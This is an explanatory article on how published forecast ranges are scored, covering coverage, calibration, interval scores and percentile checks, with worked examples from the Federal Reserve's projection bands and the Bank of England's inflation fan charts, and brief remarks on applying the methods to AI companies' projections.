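# How institutions' published forecast ranges are scored, and what the record implies for AI companies' projections

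## How a published range is scored

Public institutions forecast the quantities they are responsible for. A central bank forecasts inflation, a weather service forecasts a storm's track, a health agency forecasts next month's hospital admissions, and an energy agency forecasts the price of oil. Many of them publish a range along with a best guess, giving a lower value, an upper value and the probability that the outcome will land between the two. Statisticians call this range, or band, a prediction interval. Anyone can compare the outcome with the range afterward, and statisticians and meteorologists have spent decades working out how to do that fairly. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now make dated forecasts about their own systems, so the older institutions' records can serve as a yardstick for them.

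In June 2021 the officials who set US interest rates gave 2.1% as their median projection for inflation in 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) put a 70% band around that figure, from 1.1% to 3.1%. Inflation in 2022 came to 5.7%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2023), which is 2.6 percentage points above the top of the band. (The measure is the price index for personal consumption expenditures, or PCE, from the end of one year to the end of the next.)

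One miss proves little, since a 70% band should miss three times in ten, but this miss was large. The band's width came from the average size of forecast errors over the previous 20 years. All 18 officials judged that uncertainty about inflation was higher than it had been over that period, and 13 of them thought the risks lay on the upside. The Federal Reserve warned under its chart that the band might not match their current views. A band based on the officials' own answers would have been wider than the published one and would have reached higher.

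### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the published ranges, which a checker compares with the stated probability. The Federal Reserve's June 2021 projections gave nine ranges, one each for growth, unemployment and PCE inflation in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Based on outcomes from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), seven of the nine fell inside, or 78% against a stated 70%. The two misses were inflation in 2021 and 2022. By coverage alone, the ranges were slightly too wide, even though they missed the inflation surge. Coverage counts a narrow miss the same as a miss of three percentage points.

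Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Over many forecasts, 70% bands should contain about 70% of outcomes. A forecaster whose bands contain fewer outcomes than stated is overconfident, and one whose bands contain more is underconfident. Both terms describe the width of the bands, not the forecaster's manner.

Good coverage is also easy to achieve. An inflation range from −50% to +100% will contain the outcome every year but is useless. An institution could even match its stated 90% exactly by publishing nine absurdly wide ranges and one so narrow that it was bound to miss, and readers would learn nothing from any of the ten.

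Those ranges lack sharpness, which means narrowness, regardless of the outcome. Sharpness is just as easy to fake. In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025) give the extreme case of a forecaster who puts all the probability on one value, which is perfectly sharp but probably badly calibrated. The usual way to reconcile the two comes from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, in which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". If two forecasters' ranges both contain the outcome as often as they should, this rule favors the forecaster with the narrower ranges. In an earlier conference abstract, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues also set a minimum standard for sharpness. A method's ranges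 must be narrower on average than those of a baseline, meaning a simple forecast used for comparison, such as one based only on historical records.

### The interval score

The interval score puts width and misses into one number. Write l and u for the lower and upper ends of the range, y for the outcome, and a for the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the range (0.1 for a 90% range, 0.3 for a 70% band). Then:

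- S = u − l, if y falls inside the range
- S = (u − l) + (2/a)(l − y), if y falls below l
- S = (u − l) + (2/a)(y − u), if y falls above u

Lower scores are better, though this is only a convention, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that an influential 2007 paper used the opposite one. The score is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is proportional to the size of the miss, and its rate rises with the confidence claimed, from 4 per point for a 50% range to 20 per point for a 90% range. The June 2021 inflation band was 2.0 points wide and missed by 2.6 points. Its penalty rate is 2/0.3, or 6.67, so the score is 2.0 + 6.67 × 2.6 = 19.3. The band for 2023 was equally wide but contained the outcome, so it scored 2.0.

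The factor 2/a ensures that forecasters do best by reporting the range they believe. Suppose a forecaster has a 90% range and is considering raising its upper end by a tenth of a point. The extra width always adds 0.1 to her score. If the outcome lands above the range, the miss is 0.1 smaller, which at 20 per point reduces her penalty by 2.0. Raising the end therefore improves her expected score only if she thinks the chance of landing above is more than 0.1/2.0, or 5%. If she thinks it is less, she gains by lowering the end. She has nothing left to gain when she believes that exactly 5% of the probability lies above the range and, by the same reasoning, 5% below, which is the 90% range she believes in. Her expected score changes with the upper end u at the rate 1 − (2/a)·P(y > u), which is zero when P(y > u) = a/2.

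A score is "proper" if it gives forecasters no incentive to report anything other than their true belief (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*). Many reasonable-looking scores are improper. Until the 2018/2019 season, FluSight, a flu-forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave teams credit for probability they placed near the outcome as well as on it. Practitioners found that score easier to interpret, but it was improper, so a team could score better by submitting a forecast it did not believe.

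In a made-up example, three forecasters each publish the same 80% range for inflation every year for ten years. The narrow forecaster's range is 1.7% to 2.3%, the fair one's is 1.0% to 3.0%, and the wide one's is 0.0% to 4.0%. Here a is 0.2, so the penalty for a miss is 10 for each percentage point by which inflation falls outside the range.

| Year | Outcome | Narrow (1.7–2.3) | Fair (1.0–3.0) | Wide (0.0–4.0) |
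|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 + 3.0 = 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.6 + 5.0 = 5.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 + 9.0 = 9.6 | 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 0.6 + 10.0 = 10.6 | 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
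| Coverage | | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mean score | | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The fair forecaster gets the best score, as she should. The wide forecaster has perfect coverage but the worst score. The narrow forecaster beats the fair one in six years out of ten but loses overall because of a few bad years. Without years 6 and 9, he comes out ahead of her, 1.85 to 2.0. Narrow ranges will therefore tend to score well on a record from a quiet period.

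Coverage and score can rank real forecasts differently too. Bracher and colleagues compared two models, KCDE and SARIMA, on one-week-ahead flu forecasts for the 2016/2017 season. The models' ranges were about equally wide. SARIMA's 80% ranges contained 88% of outcomes and KCDE's contained all of them, so SARIMA's coverage was closer to 80%. But SARIMA's misses were penalized heavily, and KCDE had the better average weighted interval score (which combines ranges at several probability levels with the error of the median), at 0.25 percentage points against SARIMA's 0.35.

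### Where in the forecast the outcomes land

A score ranks forecasters but doesn't show them what to fix. For that, statisticians use the probability integral transform, which records the percentile of the forecast on which each outcome landed. An outcome at the median is recorded as 50, and one with 90% of the forecast probability below it as 90. As a fraction, the percentile is F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and y is the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, with as many in any tenth of the scale as in any other. According to *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022), the statistician Philip Dawid suggested this check in 1984, and Francis Diebold and colleagues popularised it in 1998 by drawing the percentiles as a histogram. For a quantity that varies continuously, if the percentiles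 spread evenly, ranges taken from the same forecasts contain outcomes at their stated rates.

If each forecaster had a bell-shaped distribution in mind, the outcomes for the ten years in the table fell at percentiles 6, 22, 30, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70, 85 and 95 of the fair forecaster's distributions, a roughly even spread. Six of the ten fell below the 5th percentile or above the 95th of the narrow forecaster's distributions. All ten fell between the 22nd and 80th percentiles of the wide forecaster's.

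A U-shaped histogram, with outcomes piled up at both ends, means the ranges are too narrow, because outcomes keep falling where the forecaster thought them nearly impossible. A hump in the middle means they are too wide. A pile-up at only one end suggests that the centre of the forecast is biased. If outcomes keep landing on low percentiles, the forecasts were too high.

A forecaster can produce evenly spread percentiles and still be poor, however. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which the right forecast changed with the latest conditions, as it does with weather. One simulated forecaster ignored the conditions and issued the same long-run distribution every round. Her percentiles spread evenly, but her ranges were 1.41 times as wide as they needed to be. Another, from an example they credit to the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigned each forecast at random to one of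 three students. One student's forecasts were always too high, another's were always too low, and the third's were centred correctly but too spread out. Every forecast was wrong, but the percentiles were almost perfectly even because the students' errors cancelled out. Gneiting and Resin report that statisticians increasingly regard such overall checks as insufficient and want calibration to hold within groups of similar forecasts, which requires far more data than most institutions will ever have.

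### Conditions, revisions and overlap

Real records are messier than the made-up one, and three difficulties recur in nearly all of them.

Many official forecasts are conditional projections, which hold only if a stated assumption does. Federal Reserve officials submit projections that assume what each regards as "appropriate monetary policy". *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, a 2005 Bank of England review of forecasts by the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, explains that the committee published one set assuming that interest rates would stay unchanged and another assuming that they would follow the path financial markets expected. If the assumption fails, the forecaster can hardly be blamed for the whole error but will be strongly tempted to use the failure as an excuse.

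When a forecast rests on an assumption that turns out wrong, one can sometimes work out whether this made the miss larger or smaller. In June 2021 the median official thought an interest rate of 0.1% would be appropriate at the end of 2022, but the actual rate was 4.4%. Higher rates push inflation down, so if officials had kept rates near zero, 2022 inflation would if anything have been higher and the miss larger. The wrong rate assumption therefore doesn't explain why inflation fell outside the forecast range.

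Scenarios are harder to score. Reuters (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Bank of England set aside its single forecast because of the war in Iran and published three scenarios instead. In one, oil and gas prices follow the paths implied by futures markets, households cut back, and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5%. If oil prices take a different path, the outcome doesn't test that scenario. And unless the publisher says how likely each scenario is, outsiders have no probabilities to score.

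Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. According to Coroneo's *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), one of the main themes of his review was that central bank forecasts are conditional on assumptions. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) recounts his recommendation that staff highlight the errors that surprises in those assumptions do not explain. Separating out those errors is the right approach, but usually only the institution can do it, because it requires rerunning its model with the actual path of oil prices or interest rates. Outsiders mostly have to score the published range as it stands and note the assumptions beside it.

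The outcome can also change, because statistical agencies revise their estimates of economic growth for years, so the result depends on which version the checker uses. The June 2021 band for growth in 2021 ran from 5.5% to 8.5%, and the one for 2022 from 1.3% to 5.3%. In March 2023 the Federal Reserve listed actual growth of 5.7% for 2021, inside the band, and 0.9% for 2022, outside it. A later Federal Reserve release, with projections out to 2026, listed 5.4% and 0.7%, both outside. By June 2025 its figures were 5.7% and 1.3%, both inside, since the interval score counts an outcome on the edge of a band as inside. Depending on the release, the nine bands therefore contained five, six or seven outcomes, and coverage ranged from 56% to 78%, although the forecasts had not changed. Inflation in 2022 was revised from 5.7% to 6.0% over the same period, which changes the interval score but not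 whether the outcome fell inside the band. Stating in advance which data release will count avoids this problem.

Then there is luck. Suppose an institution publishes twenty 90% ranges, each independent of the others. If the ranges are honest, the chance of exactly k misses is C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the twenty miss. The expected number is two. Adding up the terms gives the chance of doing at least as badly as this:

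| Misses out of 20 | Chance of that many or more |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4.3% |
| 6 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0.2% |

Three or four misses in twenty 90% ranges are unremarkable. Five are unlikely to be bad luck by the usual 5% standard, and six or seven are enough for most purposes to conclude that the ranges are too narrow. The test is weak at detecting ranges that are too wide, because a forecaster whose ranges really hold 90% of the time has a 12% chance of no misses in twenty. It would take 29 ranges without a miss to suggest, by the same standard, that they were too wide. The test is also lenient about ranges that are too narrow, since a forecaster whose "90%" ranges hold only 80% of the time will have four misses or fewer in twenty about 63% of the time.

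All of this assumes that forecasts are independent, which published forecasts seldom are. A central bank that looks two years ahead and publishes every quarter has eight or nine forecasts outstanding at once, and one shock can make them all miss. The Bank of England gives an example in which growth has been steady at 2.5%, and the best forecast for nine quarters ahead is 2.5%. Growth then jumps to 4% and stays there. Every forecast from the nine quarters before the jump turns out too low, although the forecaster made no mistake that anyone could have corrected at the time. If 4% lies outside the ranges, the record shows nine misses in a row. Nine or more misses in twenty independent 90% ranges would happen about six times in 100,000, so a reader who assumed independence would blame the forecaster for a single surprise.

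A crude correction is to count the separate events in the record. If twenty forecasts fall into four groups of five, and the forecasts in each group all hit or miss together, then the chance of five or more misses is the chance that at least one group misses, which is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, compared with 4.3% in the table. The Bank of England had 22 two-year-ahead inflation forecasts to check in 2005, but it judged that a sample from only six years was too small for strong conclusions.

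### Observing, influencing and building

How much a miss says about the forecaster also depends on the forecaster's relation to the thing forecast.

A forecast doesn't affect a hurricane, so the distance between forecast and outcome is a clean measure of a weather service's skill. The same is nearly true of energy agencies' projections, although a government may change the law because it dislikes one.

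A central bank can influence what it forecasts. If it projects inflation above its target, it can raise interest rates, and if that works, the projection will turn out wrong because the bank acted on it. An effective bank will therefore pull outcomes toward the middle of its own ranges, making the ranges look too wide in hindsight. Epidemic forecasters have some of the same problem even though they don't set policy, since an alarming forecast may keep people at home.

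An AI company builds the thing it forecasts, and decides how much computing power to buy, what to train and when to release it. Because it knows its own plans and unreleased results, it should be able to give a narrower range than an outsider could. But it can also hit its date without having forecast well, by shipping a weaker system in the promised month or deciding afterwards what the promised capability meant. A missed date is just as ambiguous, since the research may have been harder than expected or managers may have moved staff to another project. A checker can deal with part of this problem if the company sets resolution criteria beforehand, meaning a written rule for deciding whether and when the forecast event has happened. Weather services have little need for such rules because they don't control where a hurricane lands.

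## The Bank of England's inflation fan charts

The Bank of England sets interest rates to keep UK inflation near a target, which has been 2% since December 2003. Rate changes take time to affect prices, so the Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee has to act on where it expects inflation to be in a year or two. For most of the past three decades, it published that expectation as a fan chart, with colored bands that spread out from the latest figure and show how likely inflation is to fall within each band. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, dates the charts to 1992, the year the Bank adopted an inflation target, but the fan format first appeared in 1996.

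### How the committee drew a fan

In the version of the fan chart that Bank of England staff described in 2005, inflation has a 10% chance of falling in the darkest band. Each pair of lighter bands adds another 10%, until the whole fan covers 90%. The chart leaves the remaining 10% unshaded, so it doesn't show how far outside the fan inflation might go.

The committee started with the single most likely path (the mode), which it and staff based on models, recent data and the committee's judgment. To set the width, staff measured how far outcomes had differed from the Bank's forecasts over the previous ten years, and the committee then considered whether the years ahead looked more or less uncertain than that decade. In February 2003, with a war in Iraq likely, it temporarily widened the fans. It could also tilt the fan if it thought inflation was more likely to fall on one side of the path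 than the other. By 2024 staff were using errors since 2004 and giving those of 2020 less weight. According to Bernanke, members by then rarely changed the width but adjusted the tilt more often.

To draw a lopsided fan, the Bank used a two-piece normal distribution, which is two halves of different bell curves joined at the peak. Write μ for the mode, σ₁ for the spread below it and σ₂ for the spread above it. The density at an inflation rate y is

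f(y) = 2/(σ₁ + σ₂) × 1/√(2π) × exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²))

where σ is σ₁ if y is below μ, and σ₂ if y is above it. The factor at the front makes the two halves meet at the same height and the total probability come to 1. The chance of landing above the mode is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), and the mean is μ + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁).

Suppose the most likely rate is 2.0%, σ₁ is 0.5 and σ₂ is 1.0. Then inflation has a two-in-three chance of exceeding the most likely rate, the mean is 2.4%, and the narrowest range that holds 90% of the probability runs from 1.2% to 3.6%. A reader who looked only at the darkest band would see a rate that the committee thought was probably too low.

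### The first checks

By 2005 there were enough outcomes to check. Rob Elder and three colleagues at the Bank of England counted how often inflation and economic growth had landed in the central bands of the fans published since February 1998. (Inflation here is RPIX, the retail price measure that the Bank targeted at the time.)

| Forecast | Outcomes | Inside the central 30% band | Inside the central 50% band |
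|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 11 (46%) | 15 (63%) |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 8 (36%) | 18 (82%) |
| Growth, one year ahead | 25 | 8 (32%) | 13 (52%) |
| Growth, two years ahead | 21 | 5 (24%) | 15 (71%) |

Two years ahead, 18 of 22 inflation outcomes (82%) fell inside a band that should have held half of them. The forecasts overlapped heavily, since six years of data contain only about three separate two-year periods. If the forecasts had been independent, well-calibrated fan charts would have put 18 or more outcomes in the band about once in 460 tries. At every horizon from six to nine quarters, the inflation fan charts also failed a test that roughly allows for the overlap. They passed it at shorter horizons.

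Outside economists had already seen evidence that the fans were too wide. The econometrician Kenneth Wallis found that they widened too quickly at longer horizons. Michael Clements reported that outcomes were landing closer to the center than the bands implied, as did James Mitchell and Stephen Hall. Timothy Cogley and colleagues used a different method to build a fan for UK inflation as of late 2002, and it was about half as wide as the committee's.

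Elder and colleagues were not persuaded that the fans should have been narrower. They wrote that inflation and growth had become much steadier since the mid-1990s, but nobody could yet explain why with any confidence, so nobody could know whether the calm would last. For example, the public had come to expect inflation near the target, and a large price shock might change that. A risk could have belonged in the fan even if it never materialized. This argument looks much better after 2008 and 2022, though it may have sounded like an excuse for a poor score at the time.

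The growth fans, by contrast, were too narrow at short range. One quarter ahead, 12 of roughly 30 outcomes landed above the 98th percentile of the forecast, where fewer than one would be expected if the fans were accurate. Elder and colleagues attributed most of this to data revisions. A short-range forecast of growth over four quarters relies mostly on figures that statisticians have already published, so the band is narrow. The statisticians later revised those figures, mostly upward, which moved outcomes out of the band. The committee widened the short-range growth fans in August 2005.

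### Calm years, narrow fans

The inflation fans narrowed, as their critics had wanted, because the Bank based their width on the previous ten years of forecast errors. They lost almost half their width between 1998 and 2005, as calm years replaced the volatile early 1990s in that record.

Estimates of the Bank of England's forecast uncertainty depended heavily on the period of past errors used. For forecasts about two years ahead, the standard deviation of its errors was 1.1 percentage points since 1985 but 0.4 since 1995. The committee used 0.5 for its May 2005 fan, which puts the edges of the 90% band about 0.8 points either side of the center if the fan is symmetrical. The longer record would have put them 1.8 points away.

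Inflation, by then measured by the consumer price index, reached 5.2% in September 2008. A year earlier the Bank had expected it to be close to 2%. The May 2005 fan had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead. If the mid-2007 fan was similar, its upper edge was near 2.7%, more than two points below actual inflation.

The misses after the pandemic were larger. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper by Bank staff, lists the committee's central inflation forecasts quarter by quarter from November 2021. The table below compares the committee's one-year-ahead forecasts with the outcomes. The last column shows the standard deviation that a symmetrical fan would have needed for its 90% band just to reach the outcome.

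| Published | Forecast for | Central forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Outcome minus forecast | Standard deviation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | Q4 2022 | 3.40 | 10.78 | +7.38 | 4.5 |
| Feb 2022 | Q1 2023 | 5.21 | 10.26 | +5.05 | 3.1 |
| May 2022 | Q2 2023 | 6.65 | 8.34 | +1.69 | 1.0 |
| Aug 2022 | Q3 2023 | 9.52 | 6.70 | −2.82 | 1.7 |
| Nov 2022 | Q4 2023 | 5.20 | 4.21 | −0.99 | 0.6 |
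| Feb 2023 | Q1 2024 | 3.01 | 3.59 | +0.58 | 0.4 |
| May 2023 | Q2 2024 | 3.38 | 2.04 | −1.34 | 0.8 |
| Aug 2023 | Q3 2024 | 2.78 | 2.03 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| Nov 2023 | Q4 2024 | 3.13 | 2.48 | −0.65 | 0.4 |

Any fan whose width was based on past errors would have been too narrow to include the outcomes in the top two rows. Even the errors from 1985 to 2005, which include the inflation of around 1990, have a standard deviation of only 0.7 points at this horizon. The fan published in August 2021 also missed, because its center was 8.2 points too low for the last quarter of 2022. In the lower rows, whether the outcome fell inside the fan depends on how wide the fan was when it was published.

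A band based on past errors widens only after large errors have happened. The rule called for narrow fans in 2021, before the large errors of 2022, and wider ones in 2023, when the central forecasts were already improving.

### The 2015 and 2026 evaluations

The Bank has evaluated its forecasts at length twice in the past dozen years. In 2015, its Independent Evaluation Office assessed forecasts up to 2014. According to Abiry and colleagues' summary, the office found no bias in the inflation and growth forecasts, which were more accurate than those of private forecasters and other central banks at most horizons. Forecasts of wages and unemployment did worse.

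Bank of England staff published the next evaluation in January 2026. They measured accuracy with the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. For inflation forecasts one year ahead, it rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. For forecasts two years ahead, it rose from 0.6 to 4.9.

According to a note under the table, the 3.7 covers forecasts from February 2022 onward, but this can't be right. The eight forecasts published from February 2022 to November 2023 have a typical error of about 2.2, based on the figures in the table above. The 3.7 fits only if it also includes the committee's 2021 forecasts for 2022.

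Other forecasters did no better than the Bank over 2015–25. One year ahead, the average outside forecaster's errors were about 10% larger than the Bank's, and a simple model that extrapolates inflation from its own past would have had errors about 20% larger. Two and three years ahead, the errors of all three were almost the same size. The Bank's own economic model, run without adjustments, would have done slightly better than the committee at those horizons.

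This is a reasonable defense of the central forecast, since everyone faced the same pandemic and the same war in Ukraine, but it doesn't defend the range. A range is a forecaster's estimate of how wrong she is likely to be, so if every forecaster was equally surprised, the error-based ranges they published were probably all too narrow.

The 2026 evaluation assesses only the modal forecasts, meaning the single most likely path. In a footnote, staff say they leave out the fan charts and refer readers to a 2015 paper for ways of evaluating them. The methods that Abiry and colleagues describe are also for central forecasts. So the Bank's most thorough account of its worst forecasting episode doesn't report how many outcomes fell inside its published bands.

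### Passing a test after 2022

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) compared the fans with statistical forecasts over roughly 2004 to early 2025, a period that includes 2022. Three of the team of seven are Bank economists. They checked calibration with the probability integral transform, which is the percentile of the forecast on which each outcome landed. They tested all horizons jointly in three versions, one based on the horizon with the worst result, one that gives more weight to short horizons, and one that gives more weight to long ones.

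The inflation fans passed all three at the usual 5% level. The growth fans passed only the version that favors short horizons.

The team compared the fan charts with forecasts from quantile regression, which estimates each percentile of the outcome directly from current conditions such as oil prices, inflation expectations and the tightness of the job market. For inflation, the fan charts were more accurate than the regressions except in the tails of the distribution three years ahead. For growth, the regressions did somewhat better in the tails a year or more ahead.

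Fans that missed by seven points could still pass a calibration test, because the test only counts how many outcomes fall outside the bands. A quarterly fan over those two decades gives about 80 one-year-ahead forecasts, and well-calibrated 90% bands would miss about eight of them. If the fans had missed three times around 2008, five times in 2022 and early 2023, and never otherwise, their coverage would be exactly 90%, even though they would have been too wide for most of the two decades and far too narrow in the two episodes when people most needed them.

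The size of a miss has little effect on a percentile test. An outcome just above the fan and one seven percentage points above it both fall at the top of the percentile scale. The Bank never drew the outer 10% of its distribution, so a tester using only the published fan has to treat all outcomes beyond an edge the same. The interval score adds a penalty for each point of the miss, so it would treat the November 2021 forecast very differently.

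The forecasts also overlap, so a sound test counts five neighboring misses from one energy shock as little more than a single event. With so few separate events, any fan is unlikely to fail the test. Aikman and colleagues' finding that the inflation fans are well calibrated means only that the data over the whole period don't contradict them. The fans could still have been wrong in particular parts of that period.

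Abiry and colleagues warn about the same problem in central forecasts and recommend testing shorter windows that move through the record. For example, one-year-ahead wage growth forecasts were on average 0.5 points too high in 2015–19 and 2.7 points too low in 2022–25. Averaging over the whole period obscures these errors, but a moving window of 16 quarters detects both. Because repeated testing would produce some failures by chance, they use a stricter threshold. The Bank could test its fan charts the same way, and this would be a more demanding check than the ones the charts have passed.

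### Why the forecast returns to 2%

Apart from the charts' width, skeptics complain that the central forecast is closer to a statement of intent than a prediction. Whatever inflation is today, the center of the fan tends to return to about 2% within two or three years, because the Bank's job is to get it there. In August 2021 the committee's central forecast was for inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return toward 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation peaked at 10.8% and was still 4.2% in the last quarter of 2023.

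Bernanke traces some of this to COMPASS, the economic model at the core of the Bank's forecasting. Households and firms in the model always expect inflation to be 2% in the long run and trust the central bank completely. Inflation in the model therefore always returns to 2% eventually, and one of the faults Bernanke lists is that it does so too fast. He adds that COMPASS had lost much of its influence over the forecast by the time of his review, so it can't be the full explanation.

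However, the forecast need not return to exactly 2%. The committee assumes that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect, and inflation can end up above or below target on that path. For years, the center of the fan therefore served as a signal as well as a prediction. If the committee forecast inflation above 2% in the second or third year, traders could infer that it thought they were expecting too few rate rises.

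The record of the two-year-ahead forecasts is mixed. In November 2021 the committee forecast inflation of 2.2% for the end of 2023, but it was 4.2%. In August 2022, with inflation near 10%, the committee forecast 2.00% for the third quarter of 2024, and the outcome was 2.03%. But in the same forecast it predicted 9.5% for the third quarter of 2023, when inflation was 6.7%, and wrongly assumed that energy prices would stay high.

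Over 2015–25, the two-year-ahead forecasts were 1.6 points too low on average, and all of that error came from the years after the pandemic. Bank of England staff found that a simple rescaling would have improved the three-year-ahead inflation forecasts, but it was not clear that it would have improved the shorter-range ones. One would expect the three-year-ahead forecasts to benefit from rescaling because they barely move from the target.

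The Bank replies that these are conditional projections. They take as given the market's path for interest rates, market prices for energy and the government's announced budget plans, though the committee may not believe all of these assumptions. Staff write that the forecasts "are not designed to maximise forecast accuracy". This defence has some merit. Bernanke cites February 2021, when the committee forecast high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's scheme for paying furloughed workers would end on schedule, although people widely expected an extension.

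Staff have worked out how much of the inflation misses the assumptions explain. Rerunning the August 2021 forecast with actual energy prices accounts for about half of the 8.2-point error at the peak. Abiry and colleagues account for 5.7 points by also using the actual exchange rate, interest rates, government spending and world prices. The assumptions explain little of the later misses. Energy prices fell faster than the committee assumed in the forecasts it made from late 2021 to mid-2022, which should have pulled inflation below those forecasts, but inflation two years ahead was still above them on average. Staff attribute much of that to workers and firms responding to high inflation with higher wages and prices.

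The reply is even weaker as a defense of the range. Staff based the fan's width on past forecast errors, which reflected every earlier occasion when interest rates or oil prices departed from the assumed path. (The errors in the 2005 comparison came from forecasts that assumed interest rates would never change.) The band therefore already allows for ordinary failures of the assumptions, and inflation outside it is a miss even if a failed assumption was the cause.

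### The case for dropping the charts

Bernanke recommended that the Bank stop publishing the charts, whose construction he called "uncomfortably ad hoc". He thought the spread of past errors was a defensible starting point, although it takes no account of changes in the economy or in the way the Bank forecasts. He objected mainly to the committee's adjustments to width and tilt. After watching the process and interviewing those involved, he concluded that these adjustments had little or no basis in data or quantitative analysis and gave "a false sense of precision".

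He also pointed out that the committee drew the fans for inflation, growth and unemployment separately, although a change in the risks to one should change the fans for the others. Accounting for these links would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical. Finally, hardly anyone looked at the charts, and most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty.

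He proposed replacing them with a regular section on uncertainty that would include the record of past errors, an explanation of what caused recent ones, a written discussion of the risks, and a set of alternative scenarios.

Aikman and colleagues accept part of Bernanke's criticism. They write that the charts blurred past errors with judgment, and they offer quantile regression as a method with clearer foundations, though one "only as good as past data". But their results are also the best available answer to him, because over two decades the committee's supposedly ad hoc inflation fans were better than an explicit statistical model at nearly every horizon. This doesn't show that the committee's adjustments helped, since the central forecast and the error record may account for the whole advantage. Bank staff could test this by scoring the published fans against the same fans without the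 committee's changes to width and tilt.

Public indifference is also a weak argument for dropping the fan charts. Few people read a central bank's error statistics, but those who do can hold the bank accountable for a specific number. Nobody can score a verbal discussion of risks or a scenario without a probability. Bernanke suggested publishing the record of past errors. This would preserve most of the charts' value if staff also drew those errors as a band around each new forecast, much as the Federal Reserve does, but he did not ask for that.

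The Bank has since moved in his direction. The committee used to present the forecast as its best collective judgment, and now presents it as a baseline that a majority of members consider reasonable. Bank staff describe risk assessments, scenarios and alternative interest rate paths as regular inputs alongside it, and the committee's May and November 2025 reports included scenarios in which inflation proved more persistent. In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios and no single forecast. By December 2025 Aikman and colleagues were already writing about the fan charts in the past tense.

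## The Federal Reserve's ranges built from past errors

Bernanke objected to the hand adjustments in the Bank of England's fan charts, but not to their use of past forecast errors. The Federal Reserve makes no such adjustments to its bands. Staff take the median of officials' projections and add and subtract the typical size of past forecast errors, however uncertain officials think the year ahead is.

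### Building the band

The December 2021 band for inflation in 2022 shows the whole procedure.

1. Each official submits the inflation rate she thinks most likely, given the interest rates she considers appropriate. Eighteen did so in December 2021, with answers from 2.0% to 3.2% and a median of 2.6%.
2. Staff collect forecasts that several official and private forecasters made in earlier years, at the same time of year and the same distance ahead.
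3. For each forecaster, they take the 20 most recent errors, here those for 2001 to 2020, and compute the root mean squared error, √((e₁² + … + e₂₀²)/20).
4. They average the results across forecasters, which gave 0.9 percentage points.
5. They add this figure to the median and subtract it, for a band of 1.7% to 3.5%.

If errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, 68% of outcomes would land within one root mean squared error of the forecast. The Federal Reserve rounds this to "about 70 percent".

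The method comes from *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017), by David Reifschneider of the Federal Reserve and Peter Tulip of Australia's central bank. They use six sources: the officials' own past projections, the Federal Reserve's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the president's administration and two surveys of private forecasters. The officials' record is too short to use alone, since for decades they looked at most a year and a half ahead. For inflation it isn't used at all, because the officials kept changing the price index they forecast. The other forecasters have long inflation records only for the consumer price index (CPI), so staff use CPI forecast errors as a stand-in for errors in forecasting PCE inflation.

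Using other forecasters' errors to build a range is reasonable only if all the forecasters are about equally accurate, and they are. The six forecasters' typical errors usually differ by one or two tenths of a point. In almost 90% of the comparisons Reifschneider and Tulip ran, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The forecasters also make the same mistakes in the same years. Their errors are typically correlated at 0.85 to 0.98, so pooling them adds very little information. At a correlation of 0.9, six forecasters provide about as much information on the average error as 1.1 independent ones would (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.9)). The band therefore depends on about 20 yearly outcomes, and fewer at long horizons, where the forecasts overlap.

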